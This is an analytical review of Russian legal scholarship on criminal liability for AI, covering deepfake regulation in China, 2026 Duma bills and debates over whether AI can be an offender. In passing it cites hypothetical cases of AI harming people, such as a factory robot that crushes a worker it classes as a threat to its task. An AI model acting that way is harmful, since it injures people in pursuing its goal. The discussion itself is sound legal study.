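Dremliuga puts less emphasis on punishment in his work on deepfakes. *National Legal Regulation of the Use and Dissemination of Realistic Audiovisual Fake Materials* (Dremliuga, Moiseitsev, Parin and colleagues, 2022) examines how China regulates them. China prohibits using deepfakes for unlawful purposes, such as spreading false news or damaging somebody's reputation, and requires a label on AI-generated material, but it does not ban deepfakes outright.

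The companies that provide the services bear much of the responsibility. Under draft rules discussed in the paper, they would have to verify their users' identities and stop the transmission of unlabelled material. Companies that failed to do so would face a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and in some cases criminal liability. China adopted the final version of these rules in late 2022. The Civil Code, in force since 2021, also protects a person's image from digital forgery, even if the forger did not seek a profit, and extends protection to the voice.

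The paper's discussion of criminal law mostly covers offences that already existed in China. A person who illegally obtains facial data to make a deepfake may be guilty of an offence against personal information, and a person who spreads a damaging deepfake may be guilty of defamation. Chinese lawyers disagree about whether defamation applies, because it traditionally involves speech or writing. Dremliuga and colleagues think a deepfake is a serious enough method to qualify. They say deepfakes are especially dangerous because they spread widely online and are hard to refute. This is a better reason for severity than the offender's feeling of safety. They also cite an American finding that false information travels six times faster than true information, but that research examined news stories on Twitter in general, not deepfakes.

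The paper's abstract calls the Chinese approach the best available and a possible example for other countries. Its conclusion is more cautious, saying that only time will show whether the approach works. The paper contains no draft provisions for Russia.

The weakness of labelling is that a fraudster will not label his fake. Duties on companies can help if he uses their services, but Dremliuga observed in 2021 that people can make convincing deepfakes at home. The Chinese rules are therefore more useful against casual misuse on large platforms than against organised fraud. They also give some support to the view that existing offences are enough, since the paper describes Chinese criminal law largely as applying old articles to new methods.

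### Bills in the Russian parliament

By 2026, Russian officials were proposing changes close to the one Dremliuga had suggested five years earlier. In June, the Investigative Committee, the federal agency that investigates serious crimes, called for amending Article 63 to address the use of AI, Argumenty i Fakty reported. Two separate proposals followed in July.

The first is a bill on deepfakes, which deputies from the nationalist LDPR party and the senators Yelena Afanasyeva and Vadim Dengin introduced in the State Duma, the lower house, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta. It would make the use of AI-generated video, sound or images in a crime an aggravating circumstance under Article 63. Rossiyskaya Gazeta reports that the material must either fake a person's words or actions or show a person whom AI has invented.

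The second is a much broader draft by the Investigative Committee, which needs a sponsor because it cannot introduce bills itself. According to Vesti, it would toughen liability for crimes committed with information and communication technologies, AI, VPNs (services that hide a user's location) or proxy servers. Moskva 24's *Bastrykin Calls for Heavier Sentences for Crimes with AI and VPNs* (2026) reports that Alexander Bastrykin, the Committee's head, said this would let the authorities cover all such acts. Anton Tkachev, first deputy chairman of the Duma's information policy committee, supported the idea and told the television channel Zvezda that fraudsters actively use AI.

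Dremliuga's wording is broader than the deepfake bill but narrower than the Committee's draft. All three would cover the cloned voice of a chief executive. The deepfake bill would not cover Dremliuga's examples of personalised scam letters, because they are only text, or a drug-carrying drone. The Committee's draft would cover both, but it would also cover a fraudster who used nothing more advanced than email. Most fraud now involves some communication technology, so a rule that broad would do very little to distinguish worse frauds from others.

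The deepfake bill largely avoids vagueness, because a court can usually establish whether a recording is fake. But the punishment still depends more on the tool than on the harm. A man who seduces women online for their money would face a heavier sentence if he used an AI-generated profile picture than if he used a stolen photograph of a real person, although the victims would be equally deceived.

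Another Duma deputy, Alexander Tolmachev, told Life.ru that the Committee's draft would not punish people merely for using AI. That should reassure anyone who uses a chatbot lawfully, but the burglar with the navigation app is already committing a crime, and his sentence could depend on how broadly judges interpret the new rule.

These reports all describe proposals rather than laws in force. Sheikin was still discussing the conditions for such a rule in late September 2026, and it is unclear whether parliament had adopted either proposal by December.

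## How do other Russian criminal lawyers answer?

The bills before parliament assume that the offender is a person who used AI. Russian criminal lawyers have also debated whether the AI system itself could be the offender, and which people should answer for the harm if it can't be. Lopashenko, Kobzeva and Rozhavsky (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Criminal Law Risks*, report that the overwhelming majority of scholars in Russia and in countries with similar legal thinking do not believe AI can be an offender. Those who disagree are mostly thinking of future machines. For courts today, the more important disagreement is about how to divide liability between people.

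### AI as the offender

Mosechkin (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Liability*, thinks a machine can already carry out the outward part of a crime, meaning the act and its harmful result. In one of his examples, a medical system diagnosed flu in a one-year-old with a high fever. The staff followed the treatment it recommended, and five hours later the child died of a bacterial infection. In another, a factory robot classed a worker as a threat to its task and crushed him.

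He then looks for something like guilt. He compares these two cases to carelessness, because the systems did not foresee the harm, and a self-driving car that breaks the speed limit to thoughtlessness. He admits that the resemblance to human guilt is very remote, but it is probably even weaker than he suggests. A broken thermometer can also lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis without being careless, because carelessness requires a duty to foresee harm, and only someone who can understand a duty can neglect it.

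Mosechkin concludes that, for now, harm caused by a self-learning system is innocent harm if the manufacturer and the user did everything they should have done and nobody else interfered. Prosecuting the system would make no more sense than prosecuting a pet. Before it could be prosecuted, the system would need self-awareness, with its own convictions and an understanding of ethical and legal ideas, and the law would have to recognise it as a person. Parliament could then add "artificial persons" to the Criminal Code, with their own punishments and defences. They would be liable only for crimes that suit their nature, which would exclude, for example, failing to pay child support.

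He offers no test for self-awareness. A chatbot can already discuss ethics and claim to hold convictions, but this doesn't establish whether it is self-aware. He also observes that one artificial mind could control many machines at once, but does not say what a court should do about it. If one taxi in a fleet controlled this way killed somebody, the court would have to decide whether to switch off that taxi or all of them.

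Grebenkova and Zakharova (2023), in *Problems of Criminal Law Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish weak AI, which performs particular tasks, from strong AI, which equals or surpasses human intelligence. If weak AI commits the act, they treat the programmer as the offender and the system as a tool. Strong AI, which they thought unlikely to appear within 25 to 50 years, might itself be an offender because it could plan, make reasoned decisions and draw conclusions from what it knows. Today's agents already do much of this, although nobody has shown that they are self-aware. They may therefore be close to Grebenkova and Zakharova's idea of an offender but no closer to Mosechkin's.

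Grebenkova and Zakharova also imagine a driverless car that injures someone although its user, manufacturer and developer all did their jobs properly and nobody hacked it. They say the only remaining subject of the crime is the AI. This doesn't follow, because harm can happen without anyone being guilty, as when a healthy tree that nobody neglected falls on a walker. They accept that the present Code treats such a case as innocent harm, but they see this as an omission and want a law making AI liable, with its own system of punishments. For people who use AI to commit crimes, they propose a separate offence among the crimes against public security.

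### Would it make sense to punish a machine?

The best argument for punishing AI is an analogy with companies. Many countries convict companies, although a company has no body and no feelings. Hallevy argues that if the law can use a legal fiction to convict a company, it should be able to do the same with an intelligent machine, which can meet the basic requirements for prosecution. A machine that takes in information and chooses between actions may look like a better candidate than a company, which can do neither without its staff. Convicting it would also close the liability gap, because there would always be a person or a machine to hold responsible.

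One reply is that punishment presupposes guilt. Lopashenko and colleagues accept that AI can analyse, compare and draw inferences, but argue that it has no mental processes in the sense criminal law requires. For them, the crucial requirement is an established ability to understand that an act is dangerous to society. They do not always keep to this view, writing that a chess-playing robot that broke a seven-year-old boy's finger in Moscow in 2022 "did not like" his moving too early.

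The other reply is that punishment must be able to affect whoever receives it. Under Article 43 of the Criminal Code, punishment aims to restore social justice, reform the offender and prevent new crimes. Mosechkin thinks punishing a present-day AI system could prevent new crimes, but would do less to restore justice and would almost certainly not reform the system. Reprogramming or replacing it would work better, without requiring a trial.

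Bokovnya, Begishev and colleagues (2020), in *Pressing Issues of Unlawful Application of Artificial Intelligence*, add that destroying a dangerous system would protect the public but would not be a punishment, because destruction can't reform an offender. By that reasoning, the death penalty would not be a punishment either, yet the Code still lists it as one, although Russia does not currently carry it out. Their stronger argument is that nobody has established whether AI can understand what is being done to it.

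These replies also show what is wrong with the comparison to companies. When a company is fined, its owners lose money and its managers may lose their jobs, so they have a reason to run it differently. A fine on a delivery drone would cost the drone nothing. If the owner paid, the court would be punishing the owner, and disconnecting the drone for a month would also punish the owner. The comparison is even weaker in Russia, where courts can't convict companies.

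The argument for punishing a machine would be stronger if the machine cared about its own future and behaved better under threat. But the prosecutor would still have to prove guilt, because an innocent person also suffers in prison.

### AI as a tool

Antonova (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, concludes that AI is currently only a tool or means of committing a crime, and that the offenders are the people who design, manufacture or use it. She does not rule out a different answer for strong AI, but says that the law would first have to give it legal capacity, experts would have to establish its "technical" capacity, and lawyers would have to study its mental attitude to what it does.

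Antonova's main reason for holding people liable is that they create the algorithm and that AI works by fairly strict rules. She takes this from Mosechkin, who had added that the rules are a basis for further learning. In his account of training, Dremliuga argues against this kind of reasoning, since nobody writes the rules that a neural network ends up following. He and Antonova agree that AI is a tool, but her reason does not fit the systems that worry him most very well. A better reason is that a person can be guilty without knowing exactly what harm the tool will do, as with unspecified intent.

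Antonova also relies on a code of ethics, signed by Russian technology companies in October 2021, that makes a human being or a company responsible for everything an AI system does. The code can't create criminal liability, but it suggests that developers record how their systems operate and which important decisions people made. Such records would help a court establish what a developer knew.

Antonova's view on sentencing is close to Dremliuga's but more cautious. She would consider new aggravating circumstances or qualifying features only where AI significantly affects how dangerous a crime is, a condition that Dremliuga's proposed wording does not include.

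### Dividing liability between people

In a 2024 dissertation, Fedoruk sets aside the search for signs of personality in AI and asks who is responsible for the harm. Begishev and Khisamova had tried to make that question manageable in 2019 by distinguishing four situations, and Lopashenko and colleagues adopt the same four.

| What happened | Who should be liable |
|---|---|
| Somebody made a mistake when creating the system | The developer or manufacturer, if negligent (Antonova) |
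| Somebody broke into the system and damaged or altered it | The intruder (Antonova) |
| A self-learning system took a harmful decision | Nobody at present, if everyone took proper care (Mosechkin); the developer or user, according to their guilt (Lopashenko and colleagues); possibly the AI itself in future (Grebenkova and Zakharova) |
| Criminals created the system to cause harm | The developer who built it for that purpose (Antonova) |

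The self-learning system is the only one of the four that causes serious disagreement. Antonova leaves it out of her own list and discusses it as a problem of future strong AI, but it could arise with something less advanced, such as a delivery drone that learns to take a dangerous short cut.

The situations can also overlap. If a developer lets customers retrain the drone and it then learns the short cut, the accident results from both a decision the drone reached by learning and a mistake in its design. A court cannot determine what the developer could have foreseen just by putting the case in one row or the other.

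Bokovnya and colleagues, who include Begishev and Khisamova, recommend that a court consider how independently the system acted, which algorithms it started with, how much it could have learned by itself, and what part its user played. An expert could sensibly report on all four, but the Code makes the state of mind of the developer or user decisive, and that is not among them.

Sukhodolov, Bychkov and Bychkova (2020), in *Criminal Policy for Crimes Committed Using Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, survey attempts to compare AI with an animal, an employee, a child or a Roman slave. They prefer to share liability among the people who develop and use AI, and to apply the existing rule on innocent harm where none of them is guilty. This approach requires no change to the Code.

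Dremliuga raised but did not answer a question about a person who deliberately interferes with a system's learning. N. L. Denisov suggests treating such a person like an adult who draws a child into crime, while still holding the developer responsible for failing to guard against the interference. A court could not apply that comparison now, because Article 150 concerns minors and the Criminal Code forbids analogy. It would rarely need to, since someone who trains a machine to steal is already guilty of theft if the machine succeeds.

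### Stricter rules for people

Pang and Olkhovik (2022), in *Criminal Liability for Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, compare Russian and Chinese law and propose a more radical change for machines physically or functionally joined to a person. If the machine does not affect the person's ability to understand and decide, the person is liable as usual. If it partly affects that ability, its manufacturers and engineers should be liable under "relatively strict liability". If it controls that ability, the AI should be liable and the person should not.

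Suppose a brain implant takes over a man's decisions and he attacks a passer-by. Pang and Olkhovik are right that he should go free, because he acted without guilt, but his lack of guilt does not make the implant guilty. They assume that a machine with that much control over him would be strong AI, but a simple device that malfunctioned could also deprive him of control.

They do not say clearly whether a person should also be liable when an implant only partly affects his judgement. Under Article 22 of the Code, a sane person whose mental disorder prevents him from fully understanding or controlling his actions is still liable, although the court takes the disorder into account. Parliament could adopt the same approach to implants. A man who knew that his implant sometimes made him aggressive, and ignored a warning to have it repaired, would then not escape liability merely because it influenced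 him.

Their treatment of manufacturers is harder to reconcile with Russian law. They argue that proving guilt may be too expensive or impossible when nobody can see how a system reached its decision. After an accident in a driverless car, the owner, manufacturer or programmer would therefore be liable, although each could give reasons for being excluded or bearing a smaller share. This works for compensation, which several people can divide, but using it for punishment would conflict with Article 5. Dremliuga is also concerned about opacity, but he asks for new criteria of guilt and does not propose abandoning the requirement of guilt.

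Pang and Olkhovik offer some poor evidence that machines may become dangerous in their own right. They cite the 2013 "suicide" of an Austrian robot cleaner that supposedly burned down its owner's house because it could no longer bear the housework.

Lopashenko and colleagues would keep the requirement of guilt but define it more precisely. They think crimes with direct intent cause little difficulty. They are concerned about thoughtlessness, because a vague awareness that AI might do some kind of harm is hardly foresight, and about carelessness, because courts have little basis for deciding what somebody should have foreseen. These problems are smaller when a developer has already read reports of near misses. Lopashenko and colleagues also want a clearer definition of indirect intent. Of the other authors, they are the closest to Dremliuga and Prisekina, who see a wider problem with intentional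 crimes.

They make two further proposals, one of which is to introduce criminal liability for companies that develop AI. This could help when an engineer and a manager each know only part of what they would need to foresee an accident, provided the new law let a court combine their knowledge.

The other proposal is to make it a crime to create an AI program that can revise itself without its authors' consent or against their wishes. They believe that developers already forbid this, guided by the laws of robotics. Those laws come from Isaac Asimov's science fiction and are not an engineering standard. The ban would also be hard to apply to neural networks, which can change their behaviour without rewriting any code. If it covered those changes too, it would be unclear what the authors had consented to, because a developer who lets a system keep learning agrees to changes he can't foresee.

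### Dremliuga on legal personality

Dremliuga is among those who treat AI as a tool, but in two papers he co-wrote in 2019 he accepts that AI could have its own legal status. In *Artificial intelligence as a subject of law*, Dremliuga, Mamychev and colleagues (2019) argue that no fixed list of qualities makes something a legal person. States have given that status to companies, idols and geographical features, so they could also give it to AI. People have no moral duty to do this, because current AI systems have too little in common with humans, although that could change.

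*Criteria for Recognition of AI as a Legal Person* (2019) is about when it would be wise to grant AI legal personality. According to its abstract, legislators should consider how society would react, how the new legal person would affect the legal system and people's basic rights, and why the state needs it. The abstract says that the European Union and the United States firmly oppose legal personality for military machines and leave liability with officers. It is more favourable to legal personality for robots that imitate human behaviour, because this might discourage people from mistreating them. That argument supports protecting robots but gives no reason to punish them.

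The 2019 papers are largely compatible with his later view of AI as an instrument of crime, because Parliament could give a robot some rights without making it criminally liable. Russian law already treats companies this way. A company is a legal person that can own a building and sue its neighbours, but it can't be the subject of a crime.

In 2019, Dremliuga and colleagues discussed Hallevy's proposal to punish AI and accepted his point that a legal system may recognise whatever subjects it chooses. In 2021, however, Dremliuga said that punishing AI was possible only in countries that widely accept liability without guilt. This objection applies only to Russia's present Criminal Code, because a parliament that can create a new kind of offender can also define guilt for it.

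He also does not fully develop the idea of AI's "own cognition and will". He thinks this will is real enough to complicate the guilt of the person using the system, but does not explain why it is insufficient for the system's own guilt. A possible answer is that a system can pursue a goal without understanding that the harm it does is wrong. But then a court can infer little more from its "will" than that the system is hard to predict.

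### Who has responded to him?

Dremliuga's work seems to have had little effect on this debate. Antonova, Grebenkova and Zakharova, and Lopashenko and colleagues do not cite him, although they published after his 2021 article and Antonova works in the same city. Bokovnya and colleagues and Sukhodolov and colleagues do not cite him either, but their papers appeared in 2020, when he was only beginning to publish on AI and criminal law. Mosechkin submitted his article in June 2018, too early to respond. These are only a few papers, and others may discuss him in more detail. At least one legal scholar outside Russia cites *Criteria for Recognition of AI as a Legal Person*, but only as an example of research that concentrates on humanoid robots.

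Dremliuga started the clearest disagreements himself. He criticised Vasiliev, Ibragimov and Pechatnova for treating AI as ordinary programming, and Begishev and Khisamova for defining it too narrowly. It is unclear whether any of them has replied.
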